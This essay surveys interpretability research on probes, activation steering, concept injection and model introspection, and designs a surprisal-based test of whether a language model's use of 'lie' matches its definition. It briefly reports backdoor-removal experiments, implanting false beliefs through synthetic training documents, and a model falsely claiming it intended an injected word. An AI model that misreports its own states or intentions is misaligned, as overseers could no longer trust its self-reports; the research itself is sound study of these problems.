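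| | Hidden state | Probe score | Answer score if **u** = (0.8, −0.6) | Answer score if **u** = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Direction removed | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Direction added | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 1 | 3.8 |

The vector (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to **v**, so changing the probe's score doesn't change an answer based on that vector. Scores along the two vectors could still rise and fall together across ordinary text, in which case the probe would predict the answers very well without having found anything that affects them.

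### Removing the truth directions

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) describes what looks like a real case. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to play a European scholar living in 1500. In this role, the models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The readings of linear truth probes, which learn to separate true statements from false ones, also moved towards "true".

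When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the effect of the role shrank by only 0% to 13%. If a model had gone from endorsing 5% of the falsehoods to endorsing 65%, for example, a 13% reduction would still leave it at about 57%. This is evidence against an explanation that the probe results alone might suggest, which is that the role changed what the models believed and the false answers followed from the new beliefs.

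Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the direction it found was also responsible for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A correlation of 0.9 means that the readings statistically account for 81% of the variation in the answers, so the direction looked far more important than it was. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when they were trained further with LoRA, a method that needs relatively little compute.

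Ghosh's short forum report covers only linear probes, and Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism. A removal that has little effect is also ambiguous in general, because a model may have several routes to the same answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that models recall facts through several paths, and that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. If the scholar's beliefs reach the answer by several routes, blocking one could have little effect even if it normally contributes to the answer. The truth information might also have a form that no linear direction captures. Ghosh's result therefore shows that these particular directions are not the main source of the false answers, but the models' beliefs could still influence those answers.

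### Planting a concept

Researchers can also add a direction to put a known concept into a model's activations, then ask the model whether it notices anything. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic began these experiments in 2025. Ben Brubaker calls the method "targeted digital neurosurgery" in Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026).

The procedure in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) starts with 50 randomly chosen words. For each one, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about" followed by the word, and recorded the activations just before its reply. The vector for the word is

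**v**(word) = **h**(word) − mean **h**(other words).

The subtraction removes whatever all such requests have in common. Lindsey then started a new conversation, explained to the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the vector to the activations of one layer from just before this question until the end of the reply.

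Another model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because steering makes a model more likely to talk about the concept. A model that wrote about constellations for no reason could then infer from its own text that something was wrong, without access to its activations.

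Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, with the vector added about two-thirds of the way through its layers. This is the figure for the best layer and strength that Lindsey tried, so it may be slightly flattering. In 100 control trials with no injection, neither Opus 4.1 nor any of the other released Claude models reported one. (Even a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would get through 100 trials without an error about 5% of the time.)

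Most trials failed. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The concept had clearly affected the reply, even though the model denied detecting it. At high injection strengths, the concept dominated the output, and the model rambled about vegetables or poetry or produced garbled text.

Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", which is mildly encouraging for a test about lying. But vectors with no clear meaning sometimes led the model to report an injection too. When Lindsey added random vectors, at a size corresponding to a strength of 8 instead of the usual 2, it did so in 9 trials out of 100. Negated concept vectors produced reports about as often as the originals, and the concepts the model then named followed no discernible pattern.

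Another of Lindsey's experiments tested the model's statements about its own intentions. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response as if the model had written it. When asked, the model said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had also added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before that point, the model said it had intended the word. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations and not only on the text. The second answer was false, since the model had not chosen the word in either case.

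### Explanations other than introspection

Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, does not rely on the model reading its own output, and comes from some internal recognition of the state. The last requirement excludes reports in which the model names a concept only because the injection made the word more likely. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of this recognition.

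A general bias towards answering "yes" could explain much of the apparent success. If an injection makes a model more agreeable or less certain, it will answer "yes" when asked about an injected thought, and the injected vector will then supply the right word. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". The number of "yes" answers did not increase.

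*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports a more sensitive version of this check on Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. The study measured how far an injection shifted the model's preference for "yes" over "no", both on the question about injected thoughts and on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The shift on the other questions fully explained the shift on the injected-thoughts question, at eight layers and five strengths. A forum replication, *Introspection or entropy?*, made the same kind of comparison on open-weight models and also found no sign of introspection.

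Counting answers can miss such a bias. Suppose that without an injection, log P(yes) − log P(no) is −3 for the question about thoughts and −10 for the one about breathing underwater (invented numbers, natural logarithms). A shift of 4 towards "yes" on both questions would raise the probability of "yes" from 5% to 73% on the first but leave it at about 0.2% on the second. Someone who counted answers would see a large effect on one question and none on the other. Whether this happened with Opus 4.1 depends on how strongly it favoured "no" on Lindsey's control questions.

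Alternatively, the models may detect only that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish changes to their activations from changes to their input. They argue that the models succeed by detecting anomalies in general. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection, provided the model's report meets Lindsey's requirements.

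The dispute is partly about the word "introspection", but the difference matters for a concept test. A model that can only detect that something is wrong provides roughly the same information as the N400, which indicates a poor fit but not its cause.

Some evidence suggests that models can detect more than that. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts earlier in a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's answers denied any injection, but the logit lens showed a detection signal in the intermediate layers that weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection works in language models, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

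The concepts that the researchers recovered from the model also matched the injected ones better, with the mutual information between them rising from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. A general tendency to agree can't explain the increase, because it would not favour the right concept over the other eight. The increase could still come from the injection directly pushing the model towards the right word.

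The denials may come more from how developers train models to talk about themselves than from a lack of information. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing a direction associated with refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. If half the trials contained an injection, about 90% of the model's "yes" answers would then be right. Removing this direction greatly changed what the model said, unlike removing Ghosh's truth directions. It may have uncovered knowledge that training had suppressed. However, a bias towards "yes" that appears only after an injection would produce the same pattern, and a model that refuses less would show that bias more clearly.

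In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this work, repeated the experiments on a wide range of models, and tested how much of the results other explanations could account for. Shiller also looked at how models' denials of having mental states affect their accuracy. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that the complicating factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. This weakens the case for introspection but doesn't rule it out, especially in models that outsiders cannot test.

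### Whether the strongest models are different

Planting a concept requires access to a model's activations, and only the developers of the strongest commercial models have that access. The best evidence for introspection comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, while much of the evidence against it comes from smaller, open-weight models, so a bias that fully explains the results in a model with 8 billion parameters may explain little of the results in Opus 4.1.

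Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in Lindsey's experiments, did best overall. Among the other models, success on the injected-thoughts test was not strongly related to capability. Models trained only to predict text did no better than chance once Lindsey subtracted false alarms. Later training seems to matter a lot, so a larger model won't necessarily give better reports about itself.

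More recent work at Anthropic suggests how a strong model could report on its own states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set of representations that a model can put into words, keep active and use in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The paper calls this set a workspace, after a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the workspace, it still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex abilities.

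If this is right, a model's reports about the contents of its workspace could be well grounded, but a mismatched concept may be outside that workspace. Deciding whether "lie" suits a story could be as automatic as choosing the right grammar, in which case even a model with excellent introspection might be unable to report the mismatch.

Shiller argues that researchers with special access now need to show that their models are different. They could start by running the more sensitive check for a "yes" bias on those models. Lindsey's tests also predate the release of Sonnet 4.5, and newer models could do better or worse.

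### What the two designs offer a test of concepts

Planting a concept gives researchers an internal state that they know about because they put it there. This avoids the circularity that affects tests of lie detectors. It also shows how much a model's own word is worth. Suppose that a model reports 20% of planted concepts and never reports one that isn't there. If the chance of a planted concept is 50% to begin with, a denial lowers it only to

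0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44.

A model's denial that it has some internal state would therefore be very weak evidence that the state is absent. Researchers could also use the same planted concepts to test a probe, which should detect them more often than the model reports them.

However, this method activates a concept without changing its definition. Adding the vector for "betrayal" makes the activations resemble those of a model about to discuss betrayal, but the model still counts the same acts as betrayal.

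A researcher who has found a direction that separates honest mistakes from deliberate deceptions could also remove it while the model judges new stories. If the model then starts to call honest mistakes lies, the direction contributed to how it uses the word "lie". If its judgments don't change, the direction may be irrelevant, or the model may be able to make the same judgments without it.

It would be useful to make the same change while the model *defines* a lie. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of risk-taking, applying the same steering at the same strength while a model filled in a questionnaire about itself and while it performed a risk-taking task. They compared nine ways of finding a steering vector in four open-weight models and found that largely separate directions control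 what a model says about its risk-taking and what it does. If stated and internal concepts are separate in the same way, a direction that a researcher found by asking for definitions might have no effect on how the model applies the word.

Researchers can also change a model's activation by editing a description of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. They applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with the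 difference between them.

When strong enough, this edit changed the rhyme about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The reading had identified something that affected the output. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit did not simply replace one plan with another. The descriptions can also contain false claims about the text the model is processing, which is another reason to test a reading before relying on it.

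### Side effects

All these experiments assume that adding or removing a direction changes one thing. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards their own task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt deliberately searched for vectors with these effects, so ordinary ones may be more predictable. Still, a direction that seems to mean "intends to mislead" at one strength could do something else at twice that strength, and the experimenter would have to check.

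The usual safeguard is to compare the result with the effect of random vectors of the same length. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that this equalises the size of the change but not how much it disrupts the model. A random vector may point in a direction that the later layers hardly use, while a concept vector of the same length disrupts the model's processing a great deal. If the model then reports that something is wrong, it may be responding to the disruption rather than the concept.

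The damage from steering is also easy to overlook. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors by steering 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. Steering along a direction taken from a probe worked no better than steering along random ones, although earlier work had found that this kind of probe could detect backdoors. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the harm that steering does to a model's written answers. A model's definition of a lie is a written answer, so if it changes after steering, the model may only have become worse at writing definitions.

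## Designing an N400-style test of a model's stated concept

Even without steering, a model's use of a word can also fail to match its definition of that word. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When tested on the concepts they had defined correctly, they were wrong 27.5% of the time when judging whether something was an example, and 40% of the time when producing or editing one. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then said, when asked, that the lines didn't rhyme.

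Mancoridis and colleagues call these failures potemkins, after the sham villages. They argue that people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways, so a good definition normally shows that a person understands it, whereas a model can define a haiku perfectly and still get haikus wrong. A forum critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, replies that students memorise definitions too, and that the study tested no people for comparison. The objection is fair, so we can't say whether the gap is wider in models than in people, but a developer who relies on a model's definition has a problem either way. The critique also halves all the published error rates, to undo a doubling that made a score of 1 mean guessing. The study doubled only the rate for judging examples (0.55, or 27.5% before doubling), so the two figures of 40% need no correction.

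A model that misuses a word may have a consistent but mistaken concept, or no settled concept. To tell these apart, the researchers had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. The two answers conflicted in 32% of cases for GPT-4o but only 2% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 had still got 39% of its examples wrong in the earlier task. Its concepts seem fairly stable but different from its definitions, although some of those errors may have been failures to meet the task's extra constraints.

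Newer models can be unreliable about the definitions themselves. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) altered definitions of technical terms and asked models whether they were correct. One altered definition described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the primary component. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both with reasoning on, accepted it, apparently because they filled in the missing condition from what they already knew. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. A researcher who wants a model's stated concept of a lie should therefore ask for a definition, offer definitions with and without the intention to mislead, and ask whether honest mistakes count.

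None of these studies looked at activations, and Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou didn't ask Phi-2 to define anything. The published design closest to the proposed test is probably the one in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026), which measured how much a word's ordinary meaning interferes with a new definition given in the prompt.

### Two contexts and two endings

The calendar story needs a second version, in which the woman reads her calendar correctly but tells her colleague the wrong time because she wants him to miss the start. Both versions continue with "What she had told him was a", followed by either "lie" or "mistake". Both words take the article "a", so the text before them can be identical. "Error" would need "an", which would rule out "lie" before the final word appeared.

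Let *s* be the surprisal of the ending. For each story, the researcher calculates

*D* = [*s*(misinformed, lie) − *s*(misinformed, mistake)] − [*s*(knew, lie) − *s*(knew, mistake)].

Here are invented results for two models that both define a lie as a false statement made in order to mislead:

| The speaker | Ending | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| was misinformed | a lie | 6.0 bits | 3.0 bits |
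| was misinformed | a mistake | 2.0 bits | 3.5 bits |
| knew better | a lie | 2.5 bits | 2.5 bits |
| knew better | a mistake | 5.5 bits | 3.0 bits |

For model A, *D* = (6.0 − 2.0) − (2.5 − 5.5) = 7. For model B, *D* = (3.0 − 3.5) − (2.5 − 3.0) = 0. Model A's choice of word depends heavily on what the speaker knew, as its definition requires. Model B slightly prefers "lie" in both versions.

Because surprisal is a logarithm, *D* can be converted to a ratio of odds. Model A gives "lie" 2³ = 8 times the probability of "mistake" when the speaker knew better, but only 1/16 of it when she was misinformed. The ratio of these odds is 128, or 2⁷, so *D* is 7 bits.

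Surprisal also depends on whose text the model is continuing. If the whole story looks like a page of fiction, the probability of "lie" may reflect how novelists use the word more than how the model would use it. For a chatbot, it is better to put the story in the user's message and the final sentence in the model's own reply.

### What the subtraction removes

To a first approximation, the surprisal of an ending is a sum of four parts:

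*s*(context, ending) = *f*(ending) + *g*(context) + *a*(context, ending) + *c*(context, ending).

*a* is the association between the context and the ending, and *c* is how well the ending fits according to the model's concept. The first two parts depend only on the ending or only on the context, so they cancel in *D*, as in the balanced sentences for Phi-2. They also canceled for model B, where "lie" was half a bit less surprising than "mistake" and the second context was half a bit less surprising than the first.

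The last two parts both depend on the combination of context and ending, so neither of them cancels. Suppose that the word "misreads" makes "mistake" 1.5 bits less surprising to model B, and that the phrase "wants him to miss the start" does the same for "lie". The four values become 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 and 3.0, and

*D* = (3.0 − 2.0) − (1.0 − 3.0) = 3.

Model B would then appear to take intent into account, even though it has only learned which words go together. This is the same problem as in the menu and restaurant example, and counterbalancing the endings will not remove it.

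A better remedy is to build both contexts from the same words. For example:

- Knew better: "Anna had seen the new timetable and Ben had not. Anna told Carl that the bus left at nine, as it used to. What Anna told Carl was a"
- Misinformed: "Ben had seen the new timetable and Anna had not. Anna told Carl that the bus left at nine, as it used to. What Anna told Carl was a"

The two versions differ only in the positions of two names, so any measure that depends only on which words are present has the same value for both and contributes nothing to *D*. Word order could still provide a clue, since the speaker comes first in one version and second in the other. In half of the stories, the researcher can reverse the opening sentence ("Ben had not seen the new timetable and Anna had") so that the order no longer predicts who knew.

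These stories don't state Anna's motive, and she may simply have forgotten the new time. They also depend on a single detail, as the restaurant passages did on the verb "left", and a model may fail to work out what Anna knew. The researcher can check this separately with the sentence "Anna thought that the bus left at", which should continue differently in the two versions. A model that passes this check but has a *D* near zero works out what Anna knew but doesn't use it to choose between "lie" and "mistake". It would also make sense to run a second set of stories with an explicit motive and less tightly matched wording. A *D* that is large only in the second set could come from association.

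*D* as defined here tests one part of the definition, whether the speaker knew the statement was false. Someone telling an obvious joke also knows this but isn't trying to mislead anyone, so testing for the intention to mislead requires another pair of contexts, with "joke" as the alternative ending. A third pair can test whether the statement has to be false. For example, Anna could tell Carl what she thinks is the wrong time, but it turns out to be right.

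The test also needs a comparison that should show a large difference regardless of how the model represents intent. It could compare the endings "lie" and "fact" after a true statement made in good faith and after a deliberate deception. If that comparison shows little difference, the measurement isn't working, and a *D* of zero isn't evidence about the model's concept.

### Keeping the definition out of the story

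Asking for the definition first and then presenting the stories in the same conversation would spoil the test, because models readily adopt a definition that appears in their context. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), an instruction such as "letter means mouse" changed how a model completed sentences. For "The cat chased the tiny gray", the redefinition raised the average probability of the word that the new meaning called for from 0% to 59%, and lowered that of the originally correct word from 18% to 2%. Telling a model to disregard a definition may not help. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) found that models often use a supplied definition in translation even when told to ignore it.

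If the model had already defined a lie in the conversation, the stories would measure whether it can follow a definition it has just written. A researcher could run the test with and without that definition. A model with a *D* of 0 in a fresh conversation and 7 after writing out its definition can apply the stated concept but doesn't normally do so.

### Using activations in place of surprisal

The same formula works if *s* is a probe's score, with higher scores for endings that fit badly. This version matters most when training may have changed a model's statements without changing its internal representations.

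The researcher should train the probe on endings that have nothing to do with lying, such as bakers who bake bread or poems, and then apply it to "lie" and "mistake". If the probe were trained on the lie stories themselves, using labels taken from the definition, it would appear to show that the model's concept involves intent even if the model calls every falsehood a lie. Any model that follows the story has information about what Anna knew, and the probe would detect that information.

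This assumes that ill-fitting words share a component in the activations. In the brain, whether they do seems to depend on the region. Kuperberg, Guo and Hansen (2026), in *Neural activity to unexpected words in the N400 time window*, used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of brain activity, while people read the same words as expected and unexpected endings. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds, unexpected words produced larger responses in two parts of the temporal lobe. In the lateral part, the patterns for different unexpected words resembled one another more than those for different expected words did. In the ventral part they did not, and the response was mostly specific to each word. Layers of a language model could differ in a similar way. To find a layer with a shared component, a researcher can train a probe on some words and test whether it works on words left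 out of training.

Probes also overfit easily. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token, and a linear classifier with that many weights can separate 100 stories perfectly under almost any labelling, including a random one. Its accuracy on the training stories is therefore no evidence of anything. A simpler probe limits the damage. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes one that has no fitted weights:

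score = cos(**h**, **m**₊) − cos(**h**, **m**₋),

where **m**₊ and **m**₋ are the average activations of the two classes. Even this probe has to face new stories, with all versions of a story in the same fold.

Choosing the best layer is also a form of overfitting. If 32 layers contained no signal and were independent, the largest of their 32 *z* values would be about 2.1 on average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. The researcher can choose the layer using the unrelated endings, before looking at any lie stories. Alternatively, they can flip the signs of the stories' *D* values at random, much as in the Phi-2 study, and compare the largest real result over all layers with the largest from the flipped data. One hundred stories allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of signs, far more than the 32 allowed by Phi-2's five folds.

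A probe should also beat a classifier that has only the text. Tsatsos (2026) made this comparison in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using probes that detect harmful requests. The first test set included alarming words with innocent meanings, contrasting "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" On that set, the probes reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text classifier. On requests from another source, the probes reached only 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but were benign. A probe tested on one carefully built set of lie stories may likewise look much better there than it does elsewhere.

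Surprisal and a probe may lead to different conclusions about the same model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared what six base models and their further-trained versions represented with what they answered. Probes classified negated statements as true or false with accuracy at or near the maximum in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Further training corrected those answers. When the question was whether a person or an AI had written a German text, further training made the answers worse on average, although probes separated the texts well. If *D* is large for the probe and near zero for surprisal, the model may represent the distinction but not use it when choosing the word. Removing the probe's direction, as in the previous section, would show whether the choice depends on it.

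### Noise from items

A model gives almost the same result each time it runs the same story, so the noise comes from differences between stories. One may leave the motive unclear, and another may contain a name or phrase that happens to make "lie" more likely.

Each story gives one value of *D*. If the mean over *n* stories is *δ* standard deviations above zero, then

*z* = *δ* × √*n*.

With *δ* = 0.3, 100 stories give *z* = 0.3 × √100 = 3. Ten stories give *z* = 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95, and running each story ten times still gives 0.95. A researcher who counted those runs as 100 independent observations would mistakenly report *z* = 3. Detecting an effect of this size 80% of the time takes about (2.8/0.3)² ≈ 87 stories, and an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 784.

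Published datasets can contain fewer independent items than they seem to. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, which redefined "letter" as "mouse", averaged its results over 870 word pairs. It states that the pairs are not fully independent because words and sentences recur. Thirty words can form 870 ordered pairs, so the evidence may come from about 30 words. Wang had 7,744 observations and calculated the standard errors by item, which avoids counting the same word many times.

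Paraphrases fall between reruns and new items. If a researcher writes *m* versions of each of *n* stories, and the results for versions of the same story correlate at *ρ*, the effective number of items is

*nm* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

Ten versions of each of ten stories, with a correlation of 0.8 between versions of the same story, provide about as much information as 12 independent stories, which raises *z* only from 0.95 to 1.05. Paraphrases are more useful for checking that the result doesn't depend on one wording. Wang presented the same redefinitions as a game rule, a glossary entry, a technical convention and a definition for one passage. The average interference was 3.15 for the game rule and 1.75 for the technical convention, so the wording changed the size of the effect but not its direction. *Before the Word* (2026) compared models' internal states for descriptions of objects with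 their states for the objects' names, but one result that was significant under the preregistered analysis did not hold up in later checks.

Models that reason before they answer bring back something like the noise of EEG, because the reasoning can be different every time. If individual runs vary around a story's own average with standard deviation *σ*ᵣ, and the stories vary with standard deviation *σ*ₛ, then *m* runs of each story give

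SE = √[(*σ*ₛ² + *σ*ᵣ²/*m*) / *n*].

With 100 stories, an effect of 0.3, *σ*ₛ = 1 and *σ*ᵣ = 2, one run per story gives *z* ≈ 1.3 and ten runs per story give *z* ≈ 2.5. No number of runs could raise *z* above 3, because repeated runs don't reduce the variation between stories.

Reasoning also changes what *D* means. If the model writes "she believed what she said" before choosing its word, the probability of "mistake" depends partly on that sentence. Measuring *D* with and without the reasoning would show whether the model takes intent into account only after stating it. The reasoning is a poor guide to why the model chose a word. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that written reasoning can leave out the real source of a decision, and that hidden states sometimes contain information about the answer before the reasoning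 begins.

### Taking a probe from one model to another

People's brains differ, but electrode Pz sits in about the same place on every head. Models have no such shared positions. Suppose two models have two units each, and ill-fitting words activate the first unit in one model and the second unit in the other. A probe with weights (1, 0) works perfectly in the first model but gives everything the same score in the second. The second model contains the same information, and swapping its units would fix the problem.

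Computing *D* from surprisal avoids this difficulty, because probabilities mean the same thing in any model. If *D* is computed from activations, a researcher can either train a new probe in each model or find a mapping that aligns the two models' activations. How much the difficulty matters depends on how closely the models are related.

Probes often still work after a model is trained further. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to a chatbot and a reasoning model built from each. The direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set. If rotation alone reduced the separation between the two classes, a probe would keep a share of that separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82% to 86% for the reasoning models. The probes kept 88% to 98%, so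 the angle between two models' directions was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a more detailed check. After training a model to adopt each of 30 personas, the researchers fitted a new truth probe to every version and applied the old and new probes to both the original and trained models. The new probes were almost parallel to the old one, with a cosine of about 0.97, but switching probes still shifted the average score by 0.395, more than the 0.320 shift from training the model. Someone who compared raw scores could therefore mistake a change of probe for a change of belief. *D* is less vulnerable because a shift that affects all four cells equally cancels in the subtraction.

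Reusing probes or steering directions across models of different sizes from the same family requires a mapping between their activations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used an affine map, which multiplies one model's activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They mapped the activations of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters into the space of one with 70 million, and the smaller model's probes were about as accurate on them as probes trained on the larger model. Steering directions transferred less reliably, and those that made a Gemma model answer in another language worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

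The evidence is more mixed for unrelated models. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that rotating one model's activations to match another's preserves much of the effect of steering, though directions found in the model itself still worked best. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) scored each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) by how well a probe could use its output to separate truthful answers from invented ones. Between the language model Vicuna and versions of it that also process images, the scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.64, even when the test data differed. Between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral, they correlated at 0.04 to 0.08. This rules out copying a list of useful heads from one family to another. The two models may still represent truth in the same way, since there is no reason to expect head number 12 to have the same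 function in both.

Some researchers expect all good models to end up with similar representations, an idea known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, alignment should get easier as models improve. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the evidence is an artefact. Common measures of similarity rise with the number of units, even when two sets of activations are unrelated. They rise again when researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, and two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the correspondence between inputs to see how much similarity arises by chance. After they corrected for chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, but not on the distances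 between them.

This weakens the case for a universal mismatch probe, because a linear probe depends on overall geometry. Two models could both place the calendar story near other stories about honest errors, yet place those stories in quite different positions relative to deliberate lies. The question isn't settled, though, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that four studies of convergence applied different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

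There seems to be no direct test of whether a probe transfers between two models that differ only in their random seed. Transfer would be surprising without first aligning the models' internal representations, since the seed influences what each unit learns to do. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) addressed a related question about attention heads that help a model distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, and repeated the whole search separately in nine copies of a small Pythia model trained from different seeds.

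Repeating the search is the safer choice for a test of concepts too. An affine map between two layers of 4,096 units has almost 17 million parameters, so it can overfit as badly as a probe. Training a new probe on the unrelated endings needs no map, and the researcher can check that the probe works in each model before applying it to "lie". Without this check, a failed transfer is hard to interpret. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) studied grammar probes in 17 languages and found that in four of them the probe did no better than chance even in its original language, so there was nothing to transfer.

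### Models with a known mismatch

To check whether the test can detect a mismatch, researchers need models that have one. The ideal positive control would define a lie as requiring an intention to mislead but call every false statement a lie in practice. Its *D* should be close to zero, while an otherwise identical model given the same stories with normal word use should keep a large *D*.

The easiest approach is to redefine the word in the prompt, but the old meaning still interferes. Wang told models that "doctor" means "forest", then measured how strongly they preferred "forest" to "hospital" as a word related to "doctor". For comparison, the same prompt redefined a word with no strong associations, such as "class". One small Gemma model still favoured "forest" for "doctor" at odds of about 3,000 to 1, but these odds were about 5,500 times lower than in the comparison. On average, the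 old meaning interfered in all 11 models. A prompt that redefines "lie" as any false statement would probably reduce *D*, but not to zero. The definition would also be in the context, so the model would have no mismatch to detect.

Training on use alone comes closer to what is needed. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) added invented words to a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the list of numbers that represents each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. For each word, the model received no definition, only 2,100 examples of requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" followed by answers with a certain property. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. To check the reply, they substituted it for the word in the prompt and measured whether the answers had the same property.

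On average, the invented words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples, and the model's descriptions of them closed 83%. One word and its description were clearly mismatched. The word, which made the model overuse "like", closed 103% of the gap, while the description closed only 32%. Some descriptions were odd but accurate. For a word that meant "in a single sentence", the model offered "lack" as a synonym, and asking for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A definition that looks wrong to a person may therefore still match how the model uses the word, and substituting it into a prompt is a good way to check.

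An invented word is attractive for a first test of *D* because it has no old associations. One copy of a model could learn "dorp" from stories that use it for any false statement, and another from stories that use it only for deliberate ones. Researchers could create a mismatch by also training the first copy on definitions of a dorp as a deliberate falsehood. *Concept Tokens* (2026) shows that definitions alone can teach a model a new word well enough to change its behaviour, so the two kinds of training might conflict. It is an open question whether the result would be a stable mismatch or a muddle.

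Changing a familiar word such as "lie" probably requires training more of the model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on 40,000 generated documents that treated a fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. This often produced beliefs that the model applied in new tasks and defended in debate. Plausible facts worked best. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is close to the split between use and statement that a positive control needs. Smith and colleagues caution that implanting a belief sometimes fails, so each control needs checking on new tasks, as with the gender-secret models.

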